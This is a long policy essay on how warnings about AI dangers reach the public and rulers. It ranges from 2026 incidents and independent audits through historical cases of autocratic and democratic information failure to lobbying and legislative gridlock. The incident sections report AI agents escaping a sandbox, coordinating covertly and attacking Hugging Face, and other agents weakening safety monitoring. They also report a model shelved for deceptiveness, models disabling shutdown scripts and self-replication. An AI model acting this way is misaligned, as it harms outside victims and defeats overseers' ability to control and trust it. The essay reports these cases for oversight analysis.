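On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier developers published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier." SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, all from these companies. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

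This letter was much safer to sign than the 2024 letter. Senior executives signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI published a supportive statement. With so many signatories and their bosses' approval, no one who signed had much reason to fear being fired. The letter also disclosed no specific danger. It is good evidence that people who know the technology are worried, but weak evidence that an employee could safely reveal something her employer wanted to hide.

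Earlier in 2026, the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, was pressing AI companies to drop some of their limits on military use, and Anthropic had refused. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Hundreds of their employees signed a letter urging limits at their own companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. The employees were criticizing their own government over a military matter, which can lead to prison in many autocracies.

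### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. About 1,200 of its agents found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) give most of the dates.

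| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A second team, following up an automatic alert, finds related activity |
| July 5 | An outage on the message board triggers a security incident at OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
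| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19–20 | An internal alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
| September 30 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts picked up the attack, and other AI agents then analyzed a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Hugging Face also reported the break-in to law enforcement, and it did not need anyone's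 permission to disclose it to the public.

But only OpenAI, which had the logs, worked out whose agents they were, and it chose to admit they were its own. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, The Decoder reports, so the FBI might have traced the attack eventually. A less forthcoming company could have stayed unidentified for weeks or months.

For a while OpenAI disclosed little else. Fortune (2026) reports that executives at other AI companies demanded more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions. On July 29 Hugging Face published a long technical account. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared OpenAI's openness unfavorably with Hugging Face's. OpenAI had already promised a technical report, so nobody can be sure how much the pressure achieved, but it made it harder for the company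 to back out quietly.

OpenAI invited Redwood Research and METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, to investigate. Their three researchers had six days to review more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message board entries. That was too much to read, so they relied heavily on a model called Sol, which had taken part in the incident. They couldn't examine the unreleased model that ran 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI also restricted them to a period that began no earlier than June 26, a month after the first known sign of the incident. Jackson and Ford object that a company with so much at stake chose its own investigators and decided what they saw. METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers, agrees that outside investigation should not depend on a company's goodwill.

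The episode was mostly a failure as early warning. If someone on the team that saw the message board in May had understood it and told a capable regulator, the government would have had about six weeks' notice of the attack. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Several teams each saw a small part of what was happening, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an employee stayed silent out of fear. Stronger whistleblower laws do not help people who have not realized there is anything to report.

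The publicity affected what happened next. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident forced OpenAI to pause training its models, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. METR's president testified at the public Senate hearing and published his testimony as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). In mid-September a coalition of 20 organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, asks for mandatory independent audits because voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow." Kokotajlo also signed the letter.

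### What companies let outsiders see

Some companies now voluntarily share a good deal of information with outsiders. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot that assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the results.

In October METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker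 than readers of that version would suppose.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or blacked out any part of it, and it deserves credit for doing neither. But the power to veto makes reviews as a group less informative, because readers see only the ones that companies allow to be published. If a company blocked a damaging review, the public might never learn that it existed.

The next assessment went deeper, but the public saw less of it. METR used a private version of the risk report and many other internal documents to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions but explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. The contract allowed METR to disclose the removal.

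The withheld material affected how alarming the findings looked. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but put it at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in private, where its best estimate was just below two and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

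Preparing evidence for an outsider can itself uncover a problem. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. It missed a fourth, from January, which was discovered in August while staff were assembling records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, that found no other cases as serious.

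In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable." Both countries involved are democracies with a free press, but this did not bring the breach to light for at least two months. Reporters can publish only what they are told or can find out, and the evidence was in a company's logs on another continent.

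OpenAI has since become more open about such cases. By mid-October it had published 19 of them, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month it described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation for their behavior.

Newspapers can also reveal why a company held something back. In September OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model before the planned release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal added that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks, as Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Researchers elsewhere could then look for the same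 faults in their own models. However, the reporting did not prompt OpenAI's decision, which the company had already made.

### When a warning spreads dangerous knowledge

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This explanation suits a company with trade secrets, but the safety concern is also real. If AI can double the speed of AI research, a detailed account of the method would help every competitor do the same, including careless ones. Even without those details, publishing the figure might lead a rival government to speed up its own AI development.

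The same difficulty is greater with misuse. Suppose a tester finds a set of questions that gets a model to explain how to make a virus more contagious. Other developers need to know so that they can check their own models, but anyone who reads the full report can try the questions on a model whose maker has not fixed it. Public warnings about gaps in a company's safeguards carry some of the same risk. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not covered its human feedback platforms for 11 months, during which about 50,000 people had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap had ended by April, so the announcement did not help anyone exploit it. If an employee had revealed it in January, all 50,000 people would have been told that the filters were off.

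Security researchers usually tell the affected company about a fault first and the public after the repair. Hugging Face, for example, closed the hole that the agents had used, then described it publicly. This approach works less well when nobody knows how to repair the fault, or when the developer has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and can't recall the copies. In those cases a confidential report to a competent regulator is probably better than a newspaper article, at least at first. An autocracy can run a confidential channel too, so the danger of public disclosure reduces the democratic advantage, most of all for biological weapons.

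### Scientists and insiders in China

Chinese scientists warn publicly about catastrophic AI risk under their own names. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and several Chinese colleagues met Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other foreign researchers in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their joint statement named red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. At another meeting in the series, in Shanghai in July 2025, Yao, Hinton and others signed a statement calling on developers to give evidence that their systems are safe.

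Some Chinese findings are awkward for Chinese companies. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that an agent running on an Alibaba model had made a working copy of itself in 90 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for one running on a Meta model. They presented this as a warning that AI had crossed a red line. Zhang and colleagues criticized their country's preparedness just as openly.

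The Fudan team could run its tests without help from Alibaba because the company had released the model's weights. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, which gives independent scientists more access than the leading American companies do. But scientists can examine a model this way only after its release. If an unreleased model escaped control inside a Chinese company, the first warning would have to come from the company's staff or its own monitoring.

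The Chinese government encourages insiders to report dangers, at least in principle. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to set up whistleblower systems that reward and protect people who report serious violations or major hidden risks. Hidden risks could include dangers that are still legal, which most American whistleblower laws don't cover. The reports go to officials, who decide whether to share them with anyone else.

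In July 2025 an anonymous person claiming to work on Huawei's Pangu models posted a long account on GitHub, an American-owned website for programmers, accusing colleagues of passing off other companies' models as their own. Huawei had already denied copying. The post shows that a Chinese insider can reach the public, but the accusation concerned a company's honesty about its products, not a danger that the government would rather keep quiet. In November 2025 the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli said publicly at a state-organized conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, particularly on jobs. He was discussing the technology in general and revealed nothing about DeepSeek's own models.

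How safely Chinese scientists and employees can speak therefore seems to depend on whom they embarrass. Warnings about self-replicating AI are consistent with the government's own policy documents, and the Beijing and Shanghai statements do not accuse any Chinese ministry of hiding anything. Someone who did make such an accusation would have reason to fear punishment, since police reprimanded a Wuhan doctor for warning colleagues about the new coronavirus. By contrast, the Google and OpenAI employees who wrote about military AI could publicly accuse their own government of putting improper pressure on their employers.

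## Why bad news fails to reach autocratic rulers

A regulator's warning that an AI model is dangerous may pass through a deputy minister and a minister before it reaches the head of government. In an autocracy, officials may conceal the warning, or the ruler may hear it and refuse to change course. More inspectors can make concealment harder, but they don't help if the ruler dismisses whoever brings the news. Before the worst months of China's famine of 1959–61, and before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, people with the power to act had heard about the problem but did not correct it.

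### The dictator's dilemma

In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled Romania for 24 years, addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. He expected cheers, but the crowd jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the underlying problem the dictator's dilemma. The more power a ruler has, the more people fear him and the less they tell him, so he is unsure what they really think.

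Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned this into a mathematical model. Like Wintrobe, they were interested in whether a ruler knows how popular he is. The same reasoning applies to technical dangers if officials expect punishment for reporting them. Suppose officials always describe safe AI models as safe, but sometimes describe dangerous ones as safe too. After a favorable report, the ruler should believe that the model is safe with this probability:

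p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Here p is the probability the ruler gave beforehand that the model was safe, and q is the chance that officials would call a dangerous model safe. If he starts at 80 percent and officials hide one danger in ten, a favorable report raises his confidence to about 98 percent. If they are frightened enough to hide nine in ten, it rises only to about 82 percent. A ruler who understands this isn't fooled by the report, but when officials are that frightened, he learns almost nothing from it.

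The ruler then has to act without knowing whether his support is genuine. In the model, he can send out the police against an opposition that may not exist, or do nothing and risk losing power. Under a very repressive regime, the police are already on the payroll, so he sends them out to be safe. Under a moderately repressive one, he may gamble that the applause is genuine, and he sometimes loses power, as Ceaușescu did.

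An autocrat could make up for bad information about AI by halting any potentially dangerous model. But a ruler gives up far more by halting a model that is worth billions, or that the army wants, than by putting police on the street. An autocrat eager for AI is therefore more likely to take the risk of letting such a model continue.

Gehlbach and colleagues also dispute the idea that repression always makes a ruler less secure, since the police who frighten people into silence can also stop a revolt. This is discouraging for safety because a badly informed ruler who can stay in power for decades has little reason to become better informed. They examine partly competitive elections as a remedy, but while these help show how popular the ruler is, they wouldn't reveal a fault in a laboratory.

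The problem may get worse the longer a ruler relies on force. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, models a dictator who has more to lose from being overthrown each time he represses his opponents. He therefore starts choosing subordinates for loyalty rather than competence, makes more mistakes and needs more repression. Elected leaders can also surround themselves with flatterers. An opinion article in The New York Times (2026) warns that leaders who do this, including the American president, cut themselves off from expert advice. Such a president can still read his critics in the newspaper, but nobody can make him take them seriously before the next election.

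### Popper and Hayek

Two older arguments don't depend on fear. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper compared policies to scientific hypotheses. Any large policy has unforeseen consequences, and policymakers learn of them mainly through other people's complaints. A ruler who silences critics loses this evidence, even if he means well and his ministers are honest. Popper also valued democracy because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, which partly solves the problem of a ruler who hears complaints and ignores them.

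The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that much useful knowledge consists of scattered facts about particular places and moments. For example, a shipper knows which boat is leaving half empty this week. No central office can gather millions of such facts before they go out of date, but prices let people respond to them without anyone knowing them all.

Hayek argued against central planning, which is not the same as autocracy. Singapore's government leaves most prices to the market, while a democracy that runs a large industry from the capital has the problem he described. Large companies have it too, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack.

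Prices are also a poor guide to catastrophic AI risk. Most of the people a disaster would kill would not be customers of the company that caused it, so the price of its product doesn't reflect the danger to them. Popper's argument is therefore the more useful of the two for AI.

### When rulers permit bad news

Autocrats know that silence is costly, and some of them let reporters investigate. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin explain when this is in a ruler's interest. Reporters show him which subordinates are corrupt or incompetent, but they also show citizens how badly he governs. In simplified form, he should permit a report if

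value of what it reveals about subordinates > chance that it causes unrest × what he would lose

A ruler with plenty of oil can live well even if his officials govern badly, so he gains less from knowing how well they govern. "Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media" (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) compared countries over time and found that oil-rich ones had less media freedom, especially if they were not democracies.

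A ruler can also permit only some reports. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, argues that a regime may do best to allow investigations of low-level officials and to tighten limits on reporting when social tensions rise. Suppose the government permits 100 critical stories a month. Readers hear about every local scandal in a month with 60, but only 100 of them in a month with 300, and they can't tell how many more there were. People who might join a revolt therefore don't know how many others are as angry as they are, but the government doesn't hear about the other 200 scandals either.

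Studies of Chinese censorship broadly fit this account. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) analyzed millions of social media posts and reached the conclusion in their title, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 secret orders to the media and found that the central authorities mostly wanted to suppress threats to stability, while provincial officials also hid local bad news that could harm their careers.

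A report that an AI model has deceived its testers is unlikely to cause protests, which gives an autocrat a reason to permit it. But if national leaders have funded the model's developer, praised it and presented it as proof that their country can match its rivals, the report would embarrass them. It might also drive away foreign customers. An autocrat would therefore probably tolerate warnings about AI in general, or about minor companies, but restrict warnings about a national favorite, which is also the company most likely to build the most dangerous model.

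CAICT has published criticism of code-writing models from prominent Chinese developers, which is some evidence against this prediction. But it doesn't show what would happen with a model the government was relying on.

### The Great Leap Forward famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China quickly and merge its farms into giant communes. Officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state set each region's grain quota in advance, based largely on past production. When output per person fell by about 15 percent in 1959, the state took the grain anyway.

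The countryside as a whole still had enough to eat. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that the 1959 harvest left rural people with an average of 2,329 calories a day after the state had taken its share, compared with the 804 needed to prevent mass deaths. People starved because some places had kept far too little, and these were often the productive ones. A region with a history of good harvests had a high quota and usually fell further short of its target, so the state took too much of what it had grown. Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 percent of the deaths to these inflexible quotas.

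Local officials worked hard to keep the famine secret. In Xinyang, a region of Henan province, the post office confiscated more than a thousand letters begging for help, according to Michigan Public (2012). Beijing sent two senior investigators in February 1960, and in May they put the number of deaths there at 700,000, according to O'Neill's *'Xinyang was not the only place'*. Henan's party chief later admitted to more than a million. The secrecy also hid the scale of the famine from its victims. One survivor recalled in New Statesman (2012) that he had thought his family's loss was an isolated tragedy until he heard a provincial governor mention 300,000 deaths in Hubei.

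Mao received a warning before the worst of the Great Leap Forward. At party meetings in Lushan in the summer of 1959, the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy and the communes. Li Rui, Mao's personal secretary, recalls in *No Dissent* that he had expected the meetings to moderate the policy, but that instead Peng and his allies lost their posts, nobody dared to defend them and the party moved further left. Li lost his job as well.

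Deaths peaked in early 1960, about half a year later. The government did not begin a systematic response until that summer, and ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Yang Jisheng, a Chinese journalist who spent years in the archives, puts it at 36 million.

Ambition seems to have made things worse. In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) compared provincial leaders who were full members of the party's Central Committee with alternate members, who could still hope for promotion, and concluded that career incentives affected how much grain the leaders took. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests. An earlier and better-known article on it, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, now carries an expression of concern from its journal about errors and missing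 data.

Autocracy was only partly to blame. Meng and colleagues also blame weak state capacity, because poor communications kept the government from adjusting quotas to the actual harvest. A richer autocracy with markets and good telephones, as China has today, would have learned of the shortage sooner. But better communications would not have protected Peng from punishment, because he gave Mao the bad news in person.

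### Sen's claim about democracy and famine

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. He reasoned that relief is usually affordable and that elected rulers, though they don't go hungry themselves, lose office if newspapers print pictures of starving voters. He mainly compared China with India. A famine in Bengal killed two to three million people in 1943, under British rule, and India has had nothing comparable since it became independent in 1947.

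Critics of Sen have looked for exceptions. Olivier Rubin's *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009) examines food crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether these cases refute Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine and how well a democracy must work to count as functioning. None was nearly as deadly as the Chinese famine. Many autocracies have also avoided famine, so elections are not the only protection.

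Sen himself pointed out a more serious limitation. He and Jean Drèze calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that ordinary hunger and disease raised India's death rate so far above China's that the extra deaths matched the toll of the Chinese famine about every eight years. Indian voters and reporters demanded action against sudden starvation but tolerated slow, familiar deaths.

Catastrophic AI risk produces little visible evidence before the disaster. If the disaster arrives as a series of worsening accidents, Sen's reasoning favors democracies, because each accident gives voters a reason to demand action. Public pressure offers much less protection if the first serious accident is also the catastrophe.

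### Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk

Operators of a Soviet RBMK reactor stopped the nuclear reaction by lowering control rods into the core. The rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons. If a rod started from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there briefly sped up. Pressing the emergency stop could therefore increase the reactor's power in some conditions.

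Engineers observed this effect in 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to *INSAG-7* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the reactor's designers told other plants that they planned to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never did, apparently because they thought the dangerous conditions would not occur.

On April 26, 1986, operators testing reactor 4 at Chernobyl withdrew almost all of its control rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded within seconds. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and UN agencies later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Other estimates are much higher. At a conference in Vienna that August, Soviet delegates put most of the blame on the operators, who had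 not understood that pressing the button could cause a power surge.

Something similar had happened in the United States. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged the company to warn other plants, but it had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake and part of the core melted. The accident released little radiation, partly because the reactor had a strong containment building, which Chernobyl's lacked.

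Both countries therefore failed to pass on a known warning before their accidents, but they differed more afterwards. A presidential commission made the American failure public within seven months, while the international account of Chernobyl took more than six years to shift its emphasis from the operators to the reactor's design.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory was part of a weapons program that violated an international treaty. The military knew what the laboratory handled, but the doctors treating the patients did not. Officials concealed the leak by blaming contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, secretly kept notes and tissue samples.

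In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979 and was now Russia's president, acknowledged that the military was responsible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues confirmed this in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) by mapping where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

At Sverdlovsk the state hid the danger from people below it who could have used the information. Doctors who know that patients have inhaled anthrax can look for early cases and treat them while treatment can still work. If a dangerous AI model escaped from a secret laboratory, the network engineers best placed to contain it might likewise have the wrong explanation for what they were seeing.

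### Substitutes for a free press

Autocratic governments can learn things that their newspapers can't print. Reporters at Xinhua, China's state news agency, write confidential bulletins for officials as well as public articles. The central government sends out inspection teams and accepts petitions, and citizens can complain about local officials online. The Soviet Union had similar channels. In February 1979 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told the party leadership about defective work at the Chernobyl plant, which was still being built.

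These channels work badly if they run through the people they are supposed to expose. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen 2018) examines leaked emails from the propaganda department of a Chinese prefecture, the level of government below a province. Between 2012 and 2014, the department wrote 643 reports covering 3,423 online complaints. It sent some reports up to the province and kept others within the prefecture, so the emails show what it held back.

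The department was less likely to pass complaints up to the province if they accused the prefecture's own leaders of wrongdoing than if they concerned matters such as schools and pollution. It also protected county governments whose officials had worked with those leaders or came from the same place as them, but was more willing to report wrongdoing in counties without such connections. It rarely falsified anything, and because everything the province read could be true, the omissions were harder to detect and punish. Most of the complaints were still on public websites, where provincial officials could have found them if they had looked.

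This evidence comes from one prefecture and concerns corruption. For AI, it is partly encouraging, because problems that implicated nobody important did reach the province. News of a dangerous model might travel quickly if its developer had no ties to powerful officials. It would be less likely to do so if the provincial government had invested in the company, since the officials passing on the report would also be admitting their own mistake. A suspicious superior also couldn't look up a test result kept on a company's private servers, as they could with information on a public website.

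China's leaders hear about AI risk in general, but they are less certain to learn that a particular model, at a company they favor, recently failed a test. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI with a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xi Jinping spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to give early warning and respond to emergencies. The government's technical advisers have since written openly about models that disable shutdown scripts.

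### AI as a source for autocrats

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that AI could further mislead an autocrat who hopes to learn from it what his officials won't tell him. If police train a system on arrest records to find likely dissidents, it will point them toward the groups they already suspect. They then make more arrests in those groups, and the new records seem to confirm the system's predictions. Democracies have biased systems too, but the people these systems harm can protest, sue or complain to a newspaper, so somebody is likely to notice. In an autocracy, the ruler may not see the bias, since his own beliefs helped decide what the system measured.

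Farrell and colleagues offer examples rather than a systematic comparison. One is Xi's campaign against rural poverty, in which some officials moved villagers into city apartments to meet their targets. Xi later acknowledged such problems, so the bad news did eventually reach him.

A minister can now have an AI model read thousands of raw test logs instead of relying on an official's two-page summary, which could make concealment harder. But the official may still choose which logs the model receives, and language models tend to agree with their users. A ruler who asks whether his favorite company is safe may get a well-written version of what he already believed. Elected leaders can make the same mistake, but they have more critics whose answers they don't control.

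### Secret programs in democracies

The democratic advantage depends on people outside the government being able to learn about dangers. In nuclear weapons programs they usually couldn't, and democracies concealed them for decades.

In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale in northern England. The government banned milk from nearby farms, so the public knew about the accident. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full report of the official inquiry, partly because he feared that its criticisms would discourage the United States from sharing nuclear technology. Britain released the full report in 1988.

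In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. Newspapers covered the crash, and officials said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, a government expert on weapons safety, concluded in a secret memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo, which became public in 2013.

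Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013) also describes a known danger that officials were slow to correct. In 1974, engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, warned that older weapons aboard bombers on alert might detonate in an accident. The military was reluctant to pay for repairs. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered one type of missile off those bombers in 1990, after the concerns had reached Congress and the press.

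The Soviet government's cover story about Sverdlovsk lasted 13 years, less than half as long as Britain withheld the Windscale report. Regime type made less difference once the subject was secret, but it still made some. Congress could eventually press the military over unsafe weapons, and Schlosser could publish his book without going to prison.

If the American government turned frontier AI into a classified project, much of today's early warning would disappear. METR would need security clearances to review a model and permission to publish anything. An engineer who described a dangerous test to a reporter could go to prison. A victim such as Hugging Face could still announce an attack, but the government might never admit whose agents were responsible.

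Most engineers who became government employees would gain the protection of the Whistleblower Protection Act. If the information they want to report is classified, they must take it to an inspector general or another authorized recipient, not the press. Employees of intelligence agencies are covered by separate, weaker rules. Congressional committees could still demand briefings, but they would learn little without asking.

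Secrecy would have a compensating benefit if the government could stop its own project more easily than a private company's. Suppose, in the invented example of two states, classification cut the share of dangers that the open State B notices from 80 percent to 40, while direct control raised the share of those it acts on from 45 percent to 90. State B would still stop 36 dangers in 100, but it would have the same strengths and weaknesses as the secretive State A. The gain from direct control is less certain than the loss from classification. Officials who run a project have staked their careers on it, and the American military's slowness to act on the dangers of its own bombs suggests they may be no quicker to halt a project than a company would be.

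In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a partial remedy for this problem at nuclear weapons plants. Its experts have clearances but do not work for the Department of Energy, which runs the plants. The board can't order a shutdown, but it can inspect the plants, and it publishes its recommendations unless they are classified. A similar board for a secret AI project would give engineers someone to warn outside their chain of command.

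## Lobbying, gridlock and short-sighted voting in democracies

By the end of July 2026, it was public knowledge that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. By early December, Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI. Political scientists have three main explanations for why democracies fail to act on warnings: organized industries often have more influence than the public, many people can block a new law, and voters give politicians little credit for preventing disasters.

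### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a rule requiring safety tests would cost five AI developers $1 billion each, and the added safety would be worth $50 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $15 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars to defeat it. A citizen who takes a day off work to lobby her senator gives up more than $50, and she would get the same protection if other people lobbied instead.

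The imbalance is probably worse for catastrophic risk, because many of the people a rule would protect live abroad or have not been born yet, so they can't vote or donate.

AI money in American politics comes from very few people. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers and a handful of executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

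The public sometimes wins anyway. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson credited such victories to ambitious politicians and campaigners, who can make a name for themselves by championing causes whose beneficiaries are scattered. Two state legislators have taken on this role for AI: Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI bills, and Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act.

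### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before policy can change. George Tsebelis, who developed the idea in *Veto Players* (2002), showed that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move further apart.

Suppose the strictness of AI rules is rated from 0 to 10, and current policy is at 2. Each player accepts any proposal that is closer to its preference than current policy is.

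| Veto player | Preferred strictness | Would accept |
|---|---|---|
| House | 5 | Anything between 2 and 8 |
| Senate | 3 | Anything between 2 and 4 |
| President | 1 | Anything between 0 and 2 |

The House and Senate could agree on 3, but the president would veto it, and no other number suits all three. The rules stay at 2, although two of the three players want them stricter. If a new president preferred 4, he would accept anything between 2 and 6 and would not veto anything the Senate would pass. The distance between the players therefore matters as much as how many there are.

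For an American bill to become law, both chambers must pass it and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override his veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and party leaders can decline to schedule a vote. Saxena (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

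Tsebelis's theory predicts how stable policy will be but does not address whether that stability is good. If current policy in the example were at 4, the Senate and the president would both want looser rules, but the House would refuse, so the rules would stay at 4.

### Votes for relief but not for prevention

Elected politicians could overcome both obstacles if voters rewarded them for preventing disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra examined whether voters do in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), using county-level data on disaster damage, federal spending and presidential votes in American elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes in counties where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but had no detectable gain where it had spent more on preparedness.

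Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. At that rate, a president who spends $100 million on preparedness saves the country $1.5 billion and wins no votes for it. The $15 estimate is less certain than the result about voting, because places that prepare well may also differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. The estimate also comes from storms and floods, which happen often enough to show what preparation achieves, so it can't be applied to AI.

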